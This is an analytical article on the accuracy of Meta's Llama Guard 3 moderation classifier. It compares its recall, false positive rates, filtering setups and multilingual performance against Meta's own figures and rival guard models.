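| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.749 | 0.284 | 0.794 | 0.683 | 0.670 | 0.677 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.856 | 0.174 | 0.938 | 0.885 | 0.125 | 0.967 |
| GPT-4 | 0.732 | 0.525 | – | 0.636 | 0.90 | – |

The largest improvement in either card is in detecting code interpreter abuse, where the false positive rate fell from 0.670 in version 2 to 0.125 in version 3. But version 2 has no category for this kind of abuse and could barely tell abusive items from safe ones. Its F1 was 0.683, and if half the test items were unsafe, a classifier that flagged every item would get 0.67. GPT-4 flagged 90% of the safe items.

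Version 3 wrongly flagged one in eight safe items in the code test and about one in six in the search test, far above its FPR of 0.040 in ordinary English conversation. That lower figure may therefore not apply once a developer adds search or code execution to a chatbot. If Meta chose the safe test items as it chose the safe training items, many of them were borderline, and ordinary coding requests should cause fewer false alarms than these rates suggest.

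### The 8-bit version

Meta's smaller download stores each parameter as an 8-bit integer (int8) instead of a 16-bit number. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes the effect on performance as negligible. The July card has the full comparison, with the 16-bit result first in each cell:

| | Recall | F1 | FPR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English prompts | 0.943 → 0.939 | 0.947 → 0.950 | 0.057 → 0.045 |
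| Multilingual prompts | 0.899 → 0.892 | 0.900 → 0.899 | 0.054 → 0.051 |
| Tool-use prompts | 0.958 → 0.946 | 0.920 → 0.909 | 0.126 → 0.134 |
| English responses | 0.931 → 0.925 | 0.939 → 0.936 | 0.040 → 0.040 |
| Multilingual responses | 0.805 → 0.785 | 0.862 → 0.851 | 0.033 → 0.031 |
| Tool-use responses | 0.884 → 0.865 | 0.825 → 0.827 | 0.176 → 0.155 |

The changes are small, but recall fell in all six rows, and the FPR fell in four. A slightly higher threshold would have roughly this effect, so lowering the threshold a little might undo most of the change. Recall dropped most for multilingual responses, which were already the weakest row.

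*Benchmarking LLAMA Model Security Against OWASP Top 10 For LLM Applications* (2026) reported worse results for the 8-bit version. The 8-bit version detected 28% of the test's attack prompts, compared with 33% for the full model, and took more than twice as long. The difference in detection is small, and the researchers asked every model whether the prompt was safe instead of using Meta's template, so neither percentage is much of a guide to normal use. The slowdown is a better reason for caution. Storing a model in fewer bits saves memory but doesn't necessarily save time, so a developer should measure the speed on their own hardware.

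### From the test set to real traffic

For English responses, version 3 had a precision of 0.947. Like any precision figure, it depends on the share of unsafe items in the test set, which Meta doesn't give. If p is that share, then

precision = p × recall / (p × recall + (1 − p) × FPR)

Solving for p with Meta's figures gives

p / (1 − p) = (0.947 × 0.040) / (0.053 × 0.931) = 0.77

so p is about 0.43. In other words, about 43% of the responses in Meta's test were unsafe. Few real products have anything close to that.

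Here is what the same recall and FPR would mean for 10,000 responses:

| Share unsafe | Unsafe responses caught | Safe responses flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 43% (Meta's test) | 4,003 | 228 | 95% |
| 5% | 466 | 380 | 55% |
| 1% | 93 | 396 | 19% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 400 | 2% |

When 1% of responses are unsafe, version 3 catches 93 of the 100 unsafe responses, but about four out of five of its flags are wrong. Version 2 would do much worse, flagging about 802 safe responses at its July FPR of 0.081. Version 3's FPR would have to fall below 0.01, with no loss of recall, for half its flags to be correct. A higher threshold would lower recall somewhat, and Meta doesn't publish the figures a developer would need to choose one.

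The example assumes that recall and the FPR are the same outside Meta's test, but they may differ. Much of the English training data came from attempts to get harmful answers out of a chatbot. If the test data came from similar attempts, its safe responses are probably harder to classify than a recipe or a meeting summary, and the FPR in an ordinary product could be well below 0.040.

But a later test by Meta suggests the opposite. Meta's model card for Llama Guard 4, released in April 2025, gives that model's results on a new in-house test and the differences from version 3. Subtracting those differences gives version 3 a recall of about 65%, an FPR of 14% and an F1 of 53% for English responses. For the other seven languages, recall was about 45% and the FPR was 4%.

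Part of the drop from the July 2024 figures comes from the method Meta used for English, which gave each of the 13 hazard categories equal weight, so rare and difficult categories counted as much as common ones. The test items were probably harder as well. At a recall of 65% and an FPR of 14%, version 3 would catch 65 of the 100 unsafe responses in the 1% example and flag 1,386 safe ones, so fewer than one flag in twenty would be correct. Because Meta's own two tests gave such different results, developers need to run the classifier on a labeled sample of their own traffic before deciding whether it should block messages automatically or only mark them for review.

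## Testing Llama Guard 3 in a working system

A developer can run Llama Guard 3 on the user's message, the chatbot's reply, or both. An input filter stops a bad request before the chatbot uses computing time on an answer. An output filter must wait for the whole reply, so users either face a delay or see text that the software may then remove. But it classifies what the chatbot actually wrote, which is often harmless even when the prompt is worrying.

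### Filtering inputs, outputs or both

Meta compared these options by running the classifier with Llama 3 405B, then its largest chatbot model. The violation rate is the share of adversarial prompts that get a harmful answer. The false refusal rate is the share of borderline prompts that the system wrongly refuses. Borderline prompts, such as a question about how to "steal the spotlight" from a friend, sound risky but have a safe answer. The table gives the change in each rate compared with no filter.

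| | Violations: input filter | Violations: output filter | Violations: both | False refusals: input filter | False refusals: output filter | False refusals: both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | −76% | −75% | −86% | +95% | +25% | +102% |
| French | −38% | −45% | −59% | +27% | +4% | +29% |
| German | −57% | −60% | −77% | +32% | +14% | +37% |
| Hindi | −54% | −54% | −71% | +60% | +14% | +62% |
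| Italian | −34% | −34% | −48% | +27% | +5% | +29% |
| Portuguese | −51% | −57% | −65% | +35% | +13% | +39% |
| Spanish | −41% | −50% | −60% | +26% | +10% | +27% |
| Thai | −43% | −39% | −51% | +37% | +8% | +39% |

These are relative changes, so their practical size depends on the starting rates, which Meta shows only in charts. Suppose that the unfiltered chatbot gives harmful answers to 10% of adversarial prompts and refuses 2% of borderline ones (both rates are invented). The English results would then look like this for 1,000 prompts of each kind:

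| | Harmful answers | False refusals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No filter | 100 | 20 |
| Input filter | 24 | 39 |
| Output filter | 25 | 25 |
| Both | 14 | 40 |

Doubling a 2% false refusal rate adds about 20 refusals per 1,000 borderline prompts, while doubling a 20% rate would add about 200. Ordinary messages should cause fewer refusals than these prompts, which Meta chose to be difficult.

Output filtering alone looks like the better default in English. It prevents almost as many harmful answers as input filtering, with about a quarter of the extra refusals. Adding an input filter prevents 11 more harmful answers in this example but causes 15 more refusals, a trade-off that a service for children might accept. The second filter helps less than it would if the two filters made unrelated mistakes. In that case, only about 6% of violations would get past both (0.24 × 0.25), but 14% did.

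Output filtering also removed a smaller share of violations than you would expect from Meta's recall figures. Recall on Meta's labeled responses was 93% in English and 81% in the other languages, but the output filter removed 75% of violations in English and an average of 48% in the other seven. This is probably because Llama 3 405B already refuses the most blatant requests, so the harmful answers that remain are harder to recognize.

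Even with both filters, about half of the violations remained in Italian and Thai, so a developer can't assume that an Italian product will get the 86% reduction seen in English. The Italian system wasn't necessarily less safe than the English one, since the starting rates may have differed.

### Choosing categories

Meta also broke down the English reductions in violations by hazard category, to help developers decide which categories to switch off:

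| | Input filter | Output filter | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Violent Crimes | −67% | −53% | −80% |
| Non-Violent Crimes | −80% | −80% | −100% |
| Sex-Related Crimes | −75% | −75% | −88% |
| Child Sexual Exploitation | −53% | −47% | −59% |
| Defamation | −86% | −100% | −100% |
| Specialized Advice | −70% | −70% | −70% |
| Privacy | −40% | −60% | −60% |
| Intellectual Property | −88% | −100% | −100% |
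| Indiscriminate Weapons | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Hate | −36% | −82% | −91% |
| Suicide & Self-Harm | −62% | −31% | −62% |
| Sexual Content | −100% | −100% | −100% |
| Elections | −100% | −100% | −100% |

A reference tool for pharmacists, for example, could omit Specialized Advice from the prompt and lose the 70% reduction in that category. Input and output checks are separate runs of the classifier, so they can also use different category lists. Hate is a good candidate for the output list. For Suicide & Self-Harm, adding an output check to the input check brought no further reduction.

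The table shows what each category prevents but not how many false refusals it causes, because Meta reports only the overall increase. A developer who wants to drop the categories that cause the most false refusals has to find them by running harmless prompts through the classifier.

Meta also seems to have counted few violations per category. The percentages for Hate match 4, 9 and 10 out of 11, and those for Suicide & Self-Harm match 8, 4 and 8 out of 13. Larger counts in the same proportions would also fit, but if these are the real counts, catching one more response would change a percentage by 8 or 9 points.

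The 0% reduction for Indiscriminate Weapons could mean that the filter failed in that category, or that the unfiltered chatbot gave no harmful answers there, so there was nothing to reduce.

### Code tools and cyberattacks

Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) tested Llama Guard 3 in *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, a set of security tests from Meta. They used it to screen requests to misuse a chatbot's code interpreter, and compliance fell to zero. The size of the drop is unclear because they give a rate of 1% for the unfiltered 405B model, while Meta's main report on Llama 3 gives 10.4%.

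The same researchers tested requests for help with cyberattacks, which fall under Non-Violent Crimes. Filtering both inputs and outputs cut harmful answers by 50.4% for the 405B model and 53.9% for the 70B model. On borderline requests, the false refusal rate was 2% with only an output filter and 10% with both filters, so adding the input filter caused 8 more false refusals per 100 requests. The paper doesn't report how much the output filter alone reduced harmful answers, so developers can't tell how much the input filter helped.

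These tests all used single prompts with no repeated attempts. Determined attackers can still get past such filters, so Wan and colleagues also call for monitoring usage and running code in a secure sandbox (a sealed environment).

### Outside tests in English

The Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's Qwen models, tested version 3 on 14 sets of English prompts and responses in its *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). The report introduces a rival classifier, Qwen3Guard. These are average F1 scores:

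| | Prompts | Responses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.794 | 0.707 |
| ShieldGemma 9B (Google) | 0.704 | 0.622 |
| WildGuard (Allen Institute for AI) | 0.858 | 0.799 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, better mode for each dataset | 0.900 | 0.839 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode throughout | 0.862 | 0.836 |

Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", which counts as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode. The Qwen Team's published averages use whichever mode did better on each dataset. The last row, calculated from the report's individual scores, is a fairer comparison because a developer has to choose a mode without knowing the correct answers. In that row, Qwen3Guard's lead on prompts falls from 0.106 to 0.068, but its lead on responses barely changes.

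Llama Guard 3's F1 scores varied widely across datasets. When classifying prompts, it scored 0.995 on SimpleSafetyTests but 0.538 on ToxicChat. When classifying responses, it scored 0.898 on XSTest but 0.452 on SafeRLHF.

*YuFeng-XGuard* (Alibaba-AAIG, 2026) introduced another rival and reported similar averages for Llama Guard 3, 0.736 for prompts and 0.728 for responses. But Llama Guard 3's F1 on SafeRLHF was 0.889, almost double the Qwen Team's figure. Every other classifier in both reports also scored much higher on SafeRLHF in Alibaba-AAIG's, so the two teams probably used different items or labels. Scores from different papers aren't safe to compare, even when the dataset has the same name.

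Llama Guard 3 had the third-highest F1 score, 0.367, on Alibaba-AAIG's test of over-refusal. The two YuFeng-XGuard models scored about 0.42, and WildGuard scored 0.092. Llama Guard 3 seems to miss more unsafe content than several of its rivals but raise fewer false alarms, which may suit a product where unsafe messages are rare.

### Supported and unsupported languages

Chinese is not one of version 3's eight official languages. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives version 3 an average F1 of 0.456 for Chinese prompts and 0.794 for English ones. Much of that gap arises because the two languages were tested on different datasets. One was the Qwen Team's own set on politically sensitive topics, where version 3 scored 0.198. That set follows a policy against false claims about governments, historical events and public figures, which overlaps only partly with Llama Guard's categories.

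Comparing the same datasets in English and in machine translation gives a much smaller gap:

| | English F1 | Chinese F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ToxicChat prompts | 0.538 | 0.466 |
| WildGuard prompts | 0.764 | 0.703 |
| XSTest responses | 0.898 | 0.879 |
| BeaverTails responses | 0.679 | 0.661 |
| WildGuard responses | 0.695 | 0.668 |

Official support made little difference in other languages either. On RTP-LX, a multilingual set of toxic prompts, version 3 averaged 0.480 in French, Italian and Spanish, which it supports, and 0.482 in six languages that it doesn't. It scored only 0.500 in English, so the policy was probably a bigger problem there than the language. On a multilingual set of responses, it averaged 0.669 in the same three languages and 0.649 in five unsupported ones. The report doesn't list German, Hindi, Portuguese or Thai separately.

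Local speech is harder to classify. In *Lost in Localization*, Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) collected and generated 1,341 messages in Singlish, an English-based creole, and translated them into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. The researchers, several of them from Singapore's government technology agency, found that many classifiers treated talk of jumping onto the train tracks, a common way to express frustration, as a serious self-harm risk.

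| | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.548 | 0.531 | 0.528 | 0.468 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.605 | 0.542 | 0.659 | 0.738 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.790 | 0.825 | 0.843 | 0.833 |

Two features of this test put version 3 at a disadvantage. Chua and colleagues generated the difficult examples, which make up 22% of the data, using five classifiers that included version 3 but not Llama Guard 4 or Qwen3Guard. Also, about 77% of the messages are unsafe, so a filter that flagged everything would get an F1 of 0.87, higher than any of the 13 systems in the study. The scores therefore favor systems that flag often and are a poor measure of false alarms.

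In *BABELSAFE*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark in 13 language settings from AI laws and regulatory documents. Llama Guard 3 caught 34% of the simplest unsafe prompts, with a false positive rate of 3%. When the researchers reworded the prompts as professional or bureaucratic inquiries, it caught 3%. Qwen3Guard 8B caught 44% and 4%, so Llama Guard 3's default policy is probably not the only one that covers few of the rules in these documents.

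The researchers gave the relevant rule to their own larger model, BabelGuard-7B, and to OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. They apparently didn't give it to Llama Guard, which they describe as having fixed categories, although developers can edit them. The results are a reason not to use the default list to enforce national AI rules, but they don't show how well Llama Guard 3 would do with those rules in its prompt. The paper doesn't break down Llama Guard's scores by language.

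### Four versions on specialized policies

Most outside tests start with version 3. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, tested all four versions on policies for eight domains. They used language models to write unsafe examples and closely related safe ones. These are the F1 scores, averaged where a domain has several parts:

| | Original | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
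| Social media | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| General regulation | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| Human resources | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| Finance | 0.24 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Law | 0.12 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Education | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Code generation | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

Version 2 beats version 3 everywhere except social media, but not always for a good reason. Kang and colleagues balanced safe and unsafe examples, so it's possible to estimate the FPR from F1 and recall:

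| | Version 2: recall | Version 2: FPR | Version 3: recall | Version 3: FPR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human resources | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Code generation | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| Finance | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Law | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.73 |

In law, version 2 flagged about 92% of the safe examples, so its higher F1 has no practical value. Version 3 did worse than chance in law and no better than chance in finance. Version 2 does seem better in human resources, where its recall was more than twice version 3's at about the same false positive rate. In cybersecurity, version 3 missed more unsafe examples than version 2 but raised far fewer false alarms.

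A company enforcing a workplace conduct policy shouldn't assume that Llama Guard 3 is an improvement. But many of these policies fall outside the standard hazard categories, so the results are weaker evidence about content that Llama Guard's categories cover.

### When rivals run the tests

The teams behind Qwen3Guard, YuFeng-XGuard and BabelGuard all tested Llama Guard against their own work, often under policies closer to their own than to Llama Guard's. Alibaba-AAIG, for example, built YuFeng-XGuard on the categories and data of the S-Eval benchmark, then included S-Eval in the comparison. Without S-Eval, YuFeng-XGuard's average lead over Llama Guard 3 on responses falls from 0.129 to 0.091.

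The tests are also less independent than they look. Two come from Alibaba, and Zhaorun Chen and Bo Li co-wrote both *BABELSAFE* and *POLY-GUARD*.

Self-interest doesn't explain all of version 3's weak results. WildGuard has no connection to the Alibaba teams, yet it beat version 3 on average in both of their English comparisons. It also beat version 3 in seven of the eight domains that Kang and colleagues tested. Meta's own 2025 test also suggests that version 3 misses many harmful responses, with recall of about 65% in English. The repeated finding of low recall is credible, even though the exact size of a rival's lead is doubtful.

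### Llama Guard 4

Llama Guard 4, Meta's 2025 successor to version 3, has 12 billion parameters and reads both text and images. According to *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026), Meta made it by pruning a larger model (removing some of its parameters) and training the result further. The training data came from Llama Guard 3 and its vision version, with additional multilingual examples and conversations containing several images.

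The newer model isn't consistently better on text. It scored below version 3 on all six averages in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*:

| | Version 3 | Version 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English prompts | 0.794 | 0.759 |
| English responses | 0.707 | 0.675 |
| Chinese prompts | 0.456 | 0.441 |
| Chinese responses | 0.622 | 0.565 |
| Multilingual prompts | 0.466 | 0.417 |
| Multilingual responses | 0.658 | 0.534 |

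Alibaba-AAIG also found lower averages for version 4 on general and multilingual tests. Zhao and colleagues found a drop from 0.60 to 0.55 across six existing multilingual benchmarks. Version 4 did better in all four Singapore languages and in seven of the eight specialized domains, but its F1 on general regulation fell to 0.06.

Version 4 is also slower. Zhao and colleagues measured an average of 0.28 seconds per item on an Nvidia A100, compared with 0.11 seconds for version 3. A product that has to screen images needs version 4 or another model that can read them. For text alone, a developer should test both versions on the same labeled messages before upgrading, because the newer one may not make fewer mistakes.
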